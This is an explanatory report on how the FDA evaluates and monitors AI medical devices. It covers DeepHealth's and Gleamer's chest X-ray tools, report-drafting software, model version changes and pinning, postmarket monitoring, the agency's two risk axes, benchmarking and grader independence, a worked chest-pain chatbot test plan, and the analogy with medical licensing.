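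### A foundation model with four kinds of finding

In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, a program that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. It uses a foundation model trained on a large volume of chest images. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the same model is already used in Europe, in a version with the CE mark required for sale there, and analyzes more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

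The model may have learned thousands of visual patterns, but the product reports only four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the center of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs. A radiologist can therefore mark each result right or wrong, as with a conventional detector.

An earlier version with the same four categories shows what such a test involves. Sectra's product page *Chest Xray* identifies the US version as ChestView US, made by Gleamer and distributed by DeepHealth. Gleamer's *510(k) Summary* (2025) does not mention a foundation model, so its figures do not apply to the product cleared in September 2026.

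Gleamer first ran ChestView on 3,884 cases. The software draws a solid box around a high-confidence finding and a dotted box around one that is only possible. Counting only the solid boxes gives fewer false alarms but lower sensitivity than counting every box.

| Finding | Sensitivity, all boxes | Specificity, all boxes | Sensitivity, solid boxes | Specificity, solid boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
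| Nodule | 82.9% | 95.6% | 48.2% | 99.4% |
| Center of the chest | 79.3% | 97.5% | 53.5% | 99.2% |
| Consolidation | 85.3% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 98.5% |
| Space around the lungs | 89.2% | 96.5% | 87.0% | 97.5% |

ChestView missed about one nodule in six when every box it drew was counted, and a doctor who trusted only the solid boxes would miss more than half. With every box counted, the confidence interval for the share of nodules detected was 80.1 to 86 percent. These error rates are large, but because they are known, a hospital can decide whether ChestView is good enough to use as a second reader.

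Gleamer then tested whether the boxes helped. Radiologists and emergency physicians each read 240 cases with and without ChestView, in two sessions at least a month apart so that they would not remember the images. The summary reports their accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating patients with the finding from those without it. With the software, the AUC rose by 0.10 to 0.16 for emergency physicians, depending on the finding, and by 0.03 to 0.06 for radiologists.

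This second study measures the doctor and the software together, so it addresses part of the problem with the Oxford chatbots, whose knowledge often didn't reach the user. But the readers looked at old images under study conditions, so the results can't show how much attention they would pay to the boxes during a busy night shift.

When ChestView finds nothing, it displays a message saying so and a list of the findings it covers. When it can't process an image, it labels the examination "OUT OF SCOPE" and displays the reason. As with IDx-DR, an assessor can list every possible output, including a refusal.

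Aidoc took this route before DeepHealth. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists two Aidoc products for sorting urgent CT scans, cleared in January and February 2026 and described in their FDA summaries as "foundation model-based". The ICE Community reported an earlier clearance for an Aidoc tool that alerts radiologists to possible rib fractures. Foundation models appeal to developers because they speed up work on new findings, and they change very little for assessors as long as each finding gets its own accuracy test.

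Even a written report can fit this pattern. In August 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for software that analyzes breast ultrasound scans. The software automates reporting as well as lesion detection, according to Reuter's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (2026). Its draft reports are structured and describe each lesion by BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard system, according to HLTH's *DeepHealth Secures FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Automation* (2026). A program can fill in such a report from a template. HHS stated a month after the announcement that the FDA had authorized no generative device, so the agency evidently doesn't count this one as generative.

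### Software that drafts whole reports

Several companies want to go further and have a model write the radiologist's entire report. In March 2026, Cognita's chest X-ray software reportedly became the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the FDA's breakthrough device designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc received the designation in June for software that would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai announced its own designation in late November.

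Breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority in the review, but the company must still submit its evidence and obtain clearance or approval before it can sell the device. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's press release, reports that 16 percent of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorization, though two of Harrison.ai's own four have. Its report-drafting software was still for investigational use only when the release came out.

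The number of findings is one obstacle. A manufacturer can measure accuracy for each finding separately, as Gleamer did, so it doesn't need to test every combination of present and absent findings, of which there are 16 for four findings and more than 10³⁰ for 100. But to know the sensitivity for one finding to within about 7 percentage points, it needs roughly 100 patients who have that finding, and some of the 100 findings will be rare.

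Free-text reports are also hard to assess because the assessor has to grade prose, which brings the same difficulties as in HealthBench and NOHARM. A report can name the right finding but put it in the wrong lung, or describe a nodule as unchanged when it has doubled in size. Harrison.ai's software also takes in earlier images, the patient's history and past reports, which allows more errors, such as a comparison with a scan that never took place.

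Harrison.ai has released promising but incomplete results. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft took 49 percent less time to finish their reports (confidence interval 43 to 54 percent). In a separate internal test on 14 important findings, the drafts contained on average 63 percent of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

Whether patients benefit depends on how many false findings the drafts add and how often a radiologist who trusts a draft misses something they would have seen without it. Neither number is in the press release. The time saved is hard to interpret without them, because a radiologist can also save time by checking less.

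### What do the limits cost?

UpDoc and Chest XRay became testable because they leave out much of what their models could do. If a patient mentions a sore throat to UpDoc and the plan doesn't cover sore throats, the system locks and tells her to seek medical attention. This prevents a dangerous increase in insulin, but it is also a form of over-triage, and if she needed a higher dose, her glucose stays high until someone unlocks the system. A radiologist who uses Chest XRay still has to look for everything outside the four categories and write the report.

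These drawbacks seem acceptable for insulin, where a mistake can kill within hours and a fixed rule works reasonably well. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes UpDoc's narrow scope and preset clinical parameters as a sign of where the FDA is heading. The approach is less suitable where the conversation is itself the treatment, as with a therapy chatbot, because a calculator can't decide what to say to the patient. Steptoe points out that the FDA has not authorized any AI device for mental health, although OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

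Many companies avoid seeking clearance by keeping their generative products outside the device rules. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that gives wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need a premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies were keeping to such uses until the FDA clarified its requirements: "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." A few generative products can reach patients through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data from actual use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

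Steptoe expects later applicants to give the model a little more of the decision each time. McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool for clinicians, partly because state laws restrict who may practice medicine. Both could be right. For example, an insulin app could let its language model choose among three plans that the clinician had approved. The model would be making a clinical decision, but a tester could still mark every choice right or wrong. If the app let the model explain in its own words why a patient's glucose was high, the tester would again have to grade free text.

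## What happens to the evidence when the model changes?

The IDx-DR trial tested a version that an outside contractor had locked. A health chatbot is harder to lock because several companies may control its parts. Its users can also change. The examples in the table are invented.

| What changes | Who changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Its supplier, or the manufacturer by choosing another | The new model gives drug doses that the old one withheld |
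| Instructions to the model | The manufacturer | A request for shorter answers leads the chatbot to leave out warnings |
| Retrieved documents | The manufacturer, or whoever publishes them | A revised guideline recommends a different antibiotic |
| Filters | The manufacturer or the supplier | A stricter filter blocks a parent's question about an overdose |
| Patients and questions | Often nobody in particular | A heart clinic starts offering the chatbot to its patients |

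A manufacturer can test changes to its own instructions before release, but if the supplier alters the model, the manufacturer may find out only when the answers change. *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post by the device regulation specialist Lenz (2026), points out a related gap in the FDA's quality rules, which govern how manufacturers design, test and document their products. After release, a design change triggers new checks under these rules, but a generative device can get worse without any distinct change to its design.

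### Pinning a version

A manufacturer that rents a model can pin it, which means its software requests a specific version by name instead of the current one. The test results then remain relevant for as long as the supplier offers that version unaltered. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises device makers to negotiate pinning and advance notice of changes with their suppliers.

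A product can stay pinned to a model version only until the supplier retires it. Old models occupy chips that could run newer ones, so suppliers have good reason to withdraw them. The product may keep working after that, but on a different model. In October 2026, for example, Google rerouted requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to another model.

Suppose a supplier gives six months' notice before retiring a model. If clinicians spend two minutes on each answer, repeating a test of 30,000 cases takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year for one person working full time. Several clinicians could share the work, but the manufacturer would have to pay for it again each time the supplier retired a model.

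A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model itself can avoid these deadlines. But an unchanged model can become outdated as medicine changes. If regulators withdraw a drug, the model may keep recommending it. The manufacturer can add the withdrawal notice to the documents the model retrieves, but that change also needs testing.

### How much do the answers change?

An update can change the kind of errors a model makes as well as their number. Kopka and colleagues tested ChatGPT models repeatedly on 45 cases and found that o4-mini-high was consistently wrong on far fewer cases than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it was right every time on only 21 cases, compared with 18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on most of the others it was right in only some runs. A manufacturer that upgraded from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o4-mini-high would have had fewer errors overall, but would have needed repeated runs to find many of the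 remaining ones.

Safety and average quality can also move in opposite directions. On HealthBench, the main version of GPT-5 was safer than o3 but had a lower average score, so a rule against any update that lowers the average score would have kept o3 in use.

These comparisons involve separately named models, all now old, so they can't show how much a small, unannounced update matters. A manufacturer that doesn't lock its product to one model version also can't tell whether a change in output comes from an update or from run-to-run variation. Xiao and colleagues had this problem with newer chatbots.

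According to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA's August discussion paper suggests using the premarket tests as a baseline and repeating them after a change. The manufacturer should then compare the versions case by case. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 cases safely and the new one 920. The new version may have corrected 60 unsafe answers and made 40 safe ones unsafe. The average is better, but the manufacturer needs to know whether any of the 40 newly unsafe answers involve heart attacks.

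Some of those 100 reversals may be run-to-run variation. To check, the manufacturer can run the old version twice on the same cases. If the two runs differ on 70 cases, the update probably didn't cause most of the reversals.

### Which changes can a manufacturer plan for?

The FDA hasn't decided how much control it wants over such updates. The options it is considering range from a record in the manufacturer's quality files to FDA authorization before each change, according to Arnold & Porter. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), like the one UpDoc has, falls between these because the FDA authorizes the listed changes and their tests in advance. The manufacturer has to file the plan with its original application, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

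A PCCP works well when the manufacturer can state the change and its test in advance. For example, the maker of software that detects nodules on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The plan could require the new version to find at least 85 percent of the nodules in a fixed set of images and to clear at least 95 percent of the images without nodules. The FDA can judge this plan before the retraining because the software will still do the same job.

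A chatbot's maker could write a similar plan for adding new editions of the guidelines the chatbot already uses. Replacing the foundation model is much harder to plan for, because the replacement may not exist when the maker applies. The new model might interpret photographs or answer questions that the old one refused. Either ability could extend the product beyond its intended use, and a test designed around the old model might not reveal it.

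Innolitics suggests a way around this problem. It compares a PCCP to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code. Similarly, the FDA could approve a demanding set of tests and let the manufacturer use any model that passes.

This is attractive, but it relies on the tests to catch errors that nobody has seen yet, and HealthBench's rubrics missed most of the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted. Lenz's more basic objection is that pass marks should follow from the product's design requirements, and the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how a manufacturer should write them for a device whose outputs vary.

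### Master files on foundation models

A manufacturer that rents a model may know little about how the supplier trained it or where it fails. The FDA has therefore suggested that suppliers could voluntarily give it a confidential file on each foundation model. The agency already accepts such "master files" for other components. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared the idea to how a drug company buys gel capsules. The capsule maker may not want to share its recipe with the drug company, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule.

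According to Hall Render, the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its supported uses and its known failures. It could also include the model's results on health benchmarks and for particular patient groups, its guardrails, the supplier's commitments about updates, and whether usage logs are available for audit. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could cite the file in its own application. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its finished product is safe.

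The FDA, as quoted by Innolitics, acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large AI company's business. A detailed file could expose trade secrets if it leaked, and promising to give notice of updates could slow the company down. Innolitics argues that openness could help a supplier attract device makers, which seems most plausible for a supplier that specializes in health care.

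Confidentiality also limits how much a file can improve safety. If the supplier tells only the FDA that its model confuses two units of measurement, FDA reviewers know about the hazard but the device maker may not. The file also describes the model at only one point in time. Device makers would benefit most from direct warning of each update, which they can get only by contract. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked for advice on such contracts and on technical controls for detecting updates.

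### Monitoring, step by step

According to Crowell & Moring, in one of the three forms of monitoring in the FDA's paper, the manufacturer reruns its tests on a schedule and compares the results with preset limits. Innolitics proposes doing this every night to detect when a supplier has changed the model without notice.

Suppose a chatbot is tested every night on the same 1,000 cases. It always passes 900 of them and has an even chance of passing each of the other 100, so it will pass about 950 on average, and between 940 and 960 on most nights. A fall to 930 would be a strong sign that something had changed. But the test can't detect failures on questions outside those 1,000 cases.

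Clinicians can look for those failures by reading a random sample of real conversations, though this is a slow way to find rare ones. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and clinicians read 500 conversations a week. They have a 39 percent chance of seeing a dangerous answer in the first week, and the chance takes six weeks to reach 95 percent. If the chatbot handles a million consultations a week, it will have given about 6,000 dangerous answers by then.

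Clinicians would find dangerous answers faster by reading suspicious conversations first. If software flags 1 percent of conversations and these include 80 percent of the dangerous ones, then 500 flagged conversations will contain about 40 dangerous answers. Clinicians still need a random sample to find what the software misses.

According to the FDA's minutes, Google's Dale Webster told an agency advisory committee in November 2024 that large-scale monitoring of generative AI is costly and slow because it requires human judgment. The FDA now asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this monitoring. They would need testing too, especially for errors they share with the model they supervise.

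When a model drafts text for a clinician, the clinician's corrections are a signal that is easier to collect. At the same meeting, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners described a study of 3,000 reports in which expert radiologists found clinically significant errors in 4.8 percent of the AI-written conclusions. After the usual editing by radiologists, the rate fell to 1 percent or 0.5 percent (the minutes give both figures). But a committee member, Peter Elkin, warned that one clinician's correction isn't always right. And a fall in corrections could mean either that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them carefully.

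The remaining method is an alarm for unusual inputs or outputs. Software can track how many messages describe chest pain, how long the answers are and how often the chatbot refuses to answer. If the chatbot in the earlier heart clinic example received 1,000 messages a day, the daily number from people having a heart attack would rise from about one to about 20, which a manufacturer could notice within a day. The alarm would show that the old test results might no longer apply, but not whether the answers were right.

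### Who should do the monitoring?

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for practical advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists topics including performance metrics, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment. MedTech Dive reported that the agency received more than 100 comments.

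Device companies mostly opposed new requirements for all products. AdvaMed, their largest lobby group, considered the existing quality rules robust, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models might not need monitoring. That is too optimistic for a chatbot, since the one in the heart clinic example became 20 times more dangerous per message although nobody had altered it.

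Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association asked for closer monitoring of higher-risk devices and warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to run complex AI systems, according to the trade magazine 24x7. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that hospitals and doctors have made a similar case about generative devices in response to the 2026 discussion paper.

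Manufacturers are better placed to rerun tests and watch for updates. But they often can't see what happened to the patient, so they need hospitals to share that information. The FDA can't simply order hospitals to share it. Sonja Fulmer told the 2024 committee that only device manufacturers are within the agency's purview.

### Why incident reports miss bad advice

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. This system works best when a failure is obvious, such as an insulin pump stopping. Bad advice is harder to notice because the patient or a doctor has to connect an injury with something the patient read days earlier.

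Omissions are the hardest errors to trace. Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller to 100 people with kidney disease without warning them of the risk, and the drug damages their kidneys. The transcripts contain no false sentence, and the patients don't know that a warning was missing. If one in five mentions the chatbot to a doctor, one in ten of those doctors suspects the advice, and half of those who suspect it file a report, the FDA will receive one report for the 100 injuries. It also won't know how many people asked the same question and weren't harmed, so it can't calculate the injury rate.

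Many harms are too small to report. Andrea Downing, who leads the patients' rights group the Light Collective, told the FDA that patients experience an AI error as "extra visits, extra tests, confusion about why their care plan changed". She wrote that such burdens rarely appear in the usual metrics. Another patient, Dan Noyes, asked for disclosure whenever a model is updated. Disclosure would at least give patients and their doctors a reason to suspect the software when its advice changes.

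### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards?

Premarket tests can't settle how a changing product will behave, so the FDA asks whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for more monitoring. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance and so has an interest in the answer, argues strongly for this. A premarket study covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring covers later versions and the people who actually use them. The cost of a study can also bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet, and delay can harm patients who would have benefited.

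The main objection is that patients would bear the early errors. Suppose the FDA accepts a test of 3,000 cases instead of 30,000, which saves clinicians 900 hours of reading. A chatbot that passes the smaller test without a dangerous answer could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers in a million consultations a week, compared with up to 100 if it had passed the larger test. Monitoring can shorten the time patients are exposed to these errors only if someone reads enough conversations and the manufacturer acts on what they find.

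A limited release would make the trade much safer. Steven Posnack suggested one at the 2024 meeting, as a "prescale" phase between testing and nationwide use. In 10,000 consultations a week, the same chatbot would give at most about 10 dangerous answers, and clinicians could read every conversation in about 330 hours. After three weeks without a dangerous answer, the manufacturer would have evidence from 30,000 consultations with real patients. This would save no reading time overall, but the manufacturer could contact anyone who received bad advice. If the supplier replaced the model in the fourth week, the manufacturer would have to repeat much of this work.

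According to Lenz, an earlier FDA guidance document allowed data collected after a device went on sale to resolve remaining questions about its effectiveness, but in practice the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data.

It's also unclear whether the FDA has the legal power to enforce controls on products after sale. The discussion paper leaves this question open, and Lenz thinks the ideas for such controls may need new authority. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed has argued the agency's existing powers are enough, while the American College of Radiology wants it to update its pathways. The agency might act despite the legal uncertainty. Covington notes that the first PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

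Enforcement would be difficult even with clear powers. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a paper from the Paragon Institute think tank, reports that former FDA commissioner Robert Califf has said the agency can't oversee AI after sale on its own. Coleman proposes focusing inspections on devices whose consistency is already in doubt. That would save resources, but it depends on someone noticing the inconsistency first.

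Before a product is sold, the FDA can withhold authorization until the manufacturer supplies the evidence. Once it is on sale, the FDA has to act against a product that patients and hospitals may depend on, and that may work well in some places and badly in others. At the 2024 meeting, Thomas Radman asked whether poor results at one hospital should lead to a recall everywhere. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham suggested giving the hospitals that use a device some responsibility for it. Many such hospitals have since asked the FDA to avoid this.

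## What could replace testing on fixed inputs and outputs?

Nobody can test a health chatbot on every message a patient might send, just as nobody tests a medical student on every illness. In its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the FDA considers building on this similarity by having a generative device pass a broad examination and then show that it works in clinical conditions. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency as taking inspiration from "how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed".

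The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states on its website that it isn't even proposing expectations about the evidence companies should submit. A manufacturer could therefore follow every suggestion in the paper and still find that the agency wants something else.

### Two meetings and a discussion paper

The FDA had already discussed the problem at two meetings of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers. At the first, in November 2024, the committee considered how to oversee generative devices throughout their time in use. In its briefing for that meeting, the FDA acknowledged "open questions" about regulating them. The second meeting, on November 6, 2025, concerned generative devices for mental health. According to a summary on Mondaq, the FDA acknowledged at that meeting that its usual processes, designed for static devices, are hard to apply to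 products that change quickly.

Covington reports that many people expected draft guidance next. The firm notes that the FDA's general policy on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. Formal policy on generative devices could take as long. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends the paper to inform future guidance. Until then, manufacturers will have to infer the agency's views from individual decisions, such as the UpDoc clearance.

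### Two axes of risk

The FDA would first place each function of a device on two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring lists four positions along it. The table gives a heart disease example for each position. The first two follow the FDA's own examples, and the other two are invented.

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives a patient's risk of a future heart attack |
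| Informational, action-directing | Urges a patient to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised by a clinician | Prepares an order for a heart tracing, which a nurse approves |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Orders the tracing itself |

The other axis is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Two functions can be equally independent but differ greatly in risk. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause fatal bleeding. Software that only gives advice can also be high-risk. According to Innolitics, the FDA gives a low rank to advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy, but a high rank to advice about adjusting insulin or going to the emergency department with chest pain.

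The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The agency is also considering whether to judge a chatbot's risk over realistic conversations, which would help with cases like the woman with a kidney infection.

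A function may also rank higher if its users can't check the output. Patients generally know less than clinicians, and generalists may know less than specialists. If software measures something or analyzes a blood sample, even a specialist may have no way to tell that a number is wrong.

Lenz compares the two axes to ISO 14971, with independence affecting the probability of harm and consequences corresponding to severity. The match is only partial, because independence mainly affects P2, the probability that a wrong output leads to harm. A more independent function leaves people fewer chances to intervene. Independence doesn't show how often the output is wrong, so a chatbot that misses one heart attack in ten would have the same position on both axes as one that misses one in 10,000. A product's position can therefore help decide how much testing it needs, but only testing can show how safe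 it is.

Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from a business federation that represents device makers and AI developers, warns against sharp boundaries between categories. If action-directing software needed a clinical trial and non-directive software didn't, a manufacturer could avoid the cost of a trial by replacing "Go to the emergency department now" with a list of heart attack warning signs, which would make the product less useful to someone having a heart attack.

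### An examination for the device

The first part of the FDA's possible assessment is benchmarking, which tests the device without patients. The manufacturer would test the finished product with its instructions, documents and filters, not the foundation model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the manufacturer would choose among them based on the product's intended use and risk.

Three elements concern safety. The device should recognize emergencies, stay within its intended scope and indicate when its answers are uncertain. Four concern clinical skill, including up-to-date knowledge, asking the right questions, calculating doses and communicating clearly. Two concern whether the device performs reliably under different conditions and for different groups of patients. The last applies to agents that carry out tasks in several steps, and includes whether they wait for a person's approval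 before doing something irreversible.

Several of these elements address weaknesses in existing tests. The reliability element includes repeated runs, rewordings, reordered information and long conversations. In the scope element, testers would try to manipulate the device into exceeding its limits, but would also count refusals of reasonable requests as failures. The element on gathering information includes follow-up questions, which the triage test of ChatGPT Health didn't allow.

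According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy or fail to represent real patients. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering whether independent organizations could maintain test sets, run parts of the assessment or supply expert graders. A shared test would let the FDA compare products directly, but it would also give every developer the same target to train for, so the organization running it would have to keep the questions private and replace them regularly.

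The second part is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods for this, all of which have weaknesses when the device is a chatbot for patients.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes past patients' messages or records | It can't ask those patients anything |
| Shadow deployment | The device receives live cases, but its output doesn't affect care | Patients never see its questions |
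| Standardized patients | Trained actors present set cases | Actors may describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | They may miss errors or disagree |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as they use the device | Rare harms may not occur |

The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. Shadow deployment, for example, could be enough for software that summarizes records, because the software can do its whole job without interacting with anyone. A chatbot has to respond to what the patient says next, so retrospective and shadow tests cover only part of its job.

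### Who may grade the answers?

Manufacturers would choose their scoring rubrics, graders and pass marks before testing. Innolitics reports that the FDA wants expert graders to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model, and would expect the same of LLM graders.

Much current practice would not meet a requirement for independent graders. OpenAI, for instance, used its own GPT-4.1 to grade its models on HealthBench. But a grader from another company can still make the same mistakes as the device, so a manufacturer would have to check for shared mistakes as well as common ownership.

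Innolitics, which has long urged the FDA to accept LLM graders, suggests having people label 1,000 reports and using an LLM to grade the other 9,000. This would save clinicians much time. However, the labeled reports may contain very few dangerous errors, so the manufacturer would need to add perhaps 100 reports known to contain such errors and present the LLM's results on those separately.

### A plan for a chest-pain chatbot

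Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot to adults who have chest pain at home. The chatbot asks about their symptoms and tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor within a day, or rest and watch for changes. On the FDA's axes, this function is informational and action-directing, and a wrong answer could be fatal. The users are patients, who mostly can't judge whether the advice is right. If the company later let the chatbot call the ambulance itself, that function would be action-taking and need a separate assessment.

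The company could begin with 1,000 emergency cases and 1,000 cases that don't need emergency care. To be 95 percent confident that the chatbot misses fewer than 1 percent of emergencies, the company can allow at most four misses in the 1,000 emergency cases. With five misses, the true rate could still plausibly be slightly above 1 percent. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 0.3 percent would pass about four times out of five.

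The company also needs a limit on false alarms, since a chatbot that sends everyone to the hospital would miss no emergencies. The limit might be 20 percent of the other 1,000 cases. Clinicians could set it by weighing crowded emergency departments and needless worry against the extra heart attacks that a more cautious chatbot would catch.

Next, the company could take 200 of the emergencies, write five versions of each and run every version three times. The 3,000 answers would still represent only 200 patients, but they would show whether the chatbot's errors depend on the patient, the wording or chance, and therefore which risk controls it needs.

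Other tests would need whole conversations. In one, a man says he has pressure in his chest but doesn't mention that he is sweating unless the chatbot asks. The tester counts how many messages the chatbot takes to recommend an ambulance. In another, his wife insists that he has heartburn. In a third, he asks how much of his father's heart medicine to take. Dosing advice is outside the chatbot's intended use, so it should decline to give a dose but still tell him to call an ambulance.

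For clinical confirmation, the company could start with 2,000 past messages to a hospital's telephone service. If one in 20 came from someone having a heart attack, the set would include 100 heart attacks. If the chatbot caught all 100, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3 percent. That is weaker than the benchmark result, but it comes from real patients' words. Actors could then test whether the chatbot asks good questions.

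The company would still not know whether patients would follow the advice, and the Oxford participants often didn't. Selling this product would be hard to justify without a prospective study, in which nurses could watch the conversations live and step in when necessary.

Suppose the study includes 100 people having heart attacks. The chatbot correctly tells 99 of them to call an ambulance, but only 80 percent of those 99, about 79 people, do so. A chatbot that gave all 100 the correct advice would raise that number only to 80. The company would save more lives by finding out why the other 20 did not call, perhaps because the warning came at the end of a long answer. A benchmark of the chatbot's medical accuracy would not have shown that people were failing to follow its advice.

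### How good is good enough?

The limits of 1 and 20 percent in this example are arbitrary, so Lenz's complaint that the FDA doesn't explain how to derive pass marks is serious. ISO 14971 also lets manufacturers choose how much risk to accept. The maker of an image detector can at least compare it with earlier detectors, but the first company to sell a chest-pain chatbot would have no similar product to use as a standard.

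The FDA suggests comparing devices with clinicians. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the comparison could be with a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards can give very different results.

Suppose 11 triage nurses assess the same 1,000 emergencies, and the median nurse misses 30. A chatbot that misses 20 would do better than that nurse but would fail the test that allows only four misses. A panel is useful for deciding the right answer to each case, but if its consensus is right by definition, someone still has to decide how often a device may disagree with it. Using the median nurse's result as the pass mark avoids that decision.

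That pass mark depends on which clinicians the company recruits. Cardiologists might miss fewer emergencies than nurses, and nurses with plenty of time might miss fewer than nurses on a busy shift. The FDA raises the choice between generalists and specialists but doesn't say which to use. Rating the clinicians is also difficult when experts disagree, as they often did about the visits in Nairobi.

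The agency recognizes that the right comparison may be between a clinician working alone and one working with the device. For a chatbot used at home, a control group like the one in the Oxford experiment would make more sense, because even a chatbot that is worse than the median nurse could help people who have no nurse to call.

Sample sizes are a further problem. Lenz expects them to be the main challenge in clinical confirmation, and the FDA has asked for advice. If a chatbot misses 2 percent of emergencies and nurses miss 3 percent, demonstrating that difference takes thousands of emergencies when the chatbot and the nurses see different patients. Fewer are needed if both assess the same cases, but that is easy to arrange with written cases and much harder in live care.

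### Is a medical license a good model?

The FDA's comparison with doctors draws on earlier work. Innolitics names three works the agency cites: an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and an article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Eglovitch quotes the FDA's summary of two recent studies, which found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. The studies proposed a system modeled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting.

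One argument for this approach is that medicine already licenses people whose behavior nobody can test exhaustively. Examiners sample a doctor's knowledge, supervisors watch the doctor work, and the license covers a defined kind of practice. The approach also fits products with several functions. A device that interviews patients, calculates doses and explains test results needs each skill assessed separately, much as a trainee does.

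In some respects, software is easier to examine than a person. A chatbot can answer 10,000 cases overnight and repeat the exam with no memory of the first attempt. The company can test the exact version it plans to sell and retest it after every update, whereas a doctor might take a similar exam only once every several years.

But an exam can predict a doctor's behavior partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. A doctor who can explain diabetic ketoacidosis in detail will almost certainly know that it needs urgent treatment. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, once recognized early ketoacidosis but didn't respond to it as an emergency, so it would have received full marks on a question about the diagnosis alone. Examiners who rely on their experience with students may therefore test a model on the wrong things.

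A chatbot's errors can also be distributed differently from those of nurses. If each nurse in a group misses 3 percent of heart attacks roughly at random, a patient who calls again will probably reach one who recognizes the problem. A chatbot might miss the same 3 percent every time, perhaps the patients who feel only nausea and pain in the jaw. The FDA's elements on wording and patient groups could reveal this failure if the tester includes enough patients with those symptoms.

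A chatbot can also handle far more consultations than a nurse. A nurse who takes 40 calls a day for 200 days a year handles 8,000 calls. A chatbot with a million consultations a week handles as many as 6,500 such nurses. If an examination wrongly passes one nurse, a limited number of people are at risk before colleagues notice. If it wrongly passes the chatbot, the same fault affects all 52 million consultations a year. This is a good reason to set a higher standard for a widely used chatbot than for a single nurse, yet neither of the FDA's axes includes the number of users. Scale can also help, because one correction improves every later consultation, while retraining 6,500 nurses would take months.

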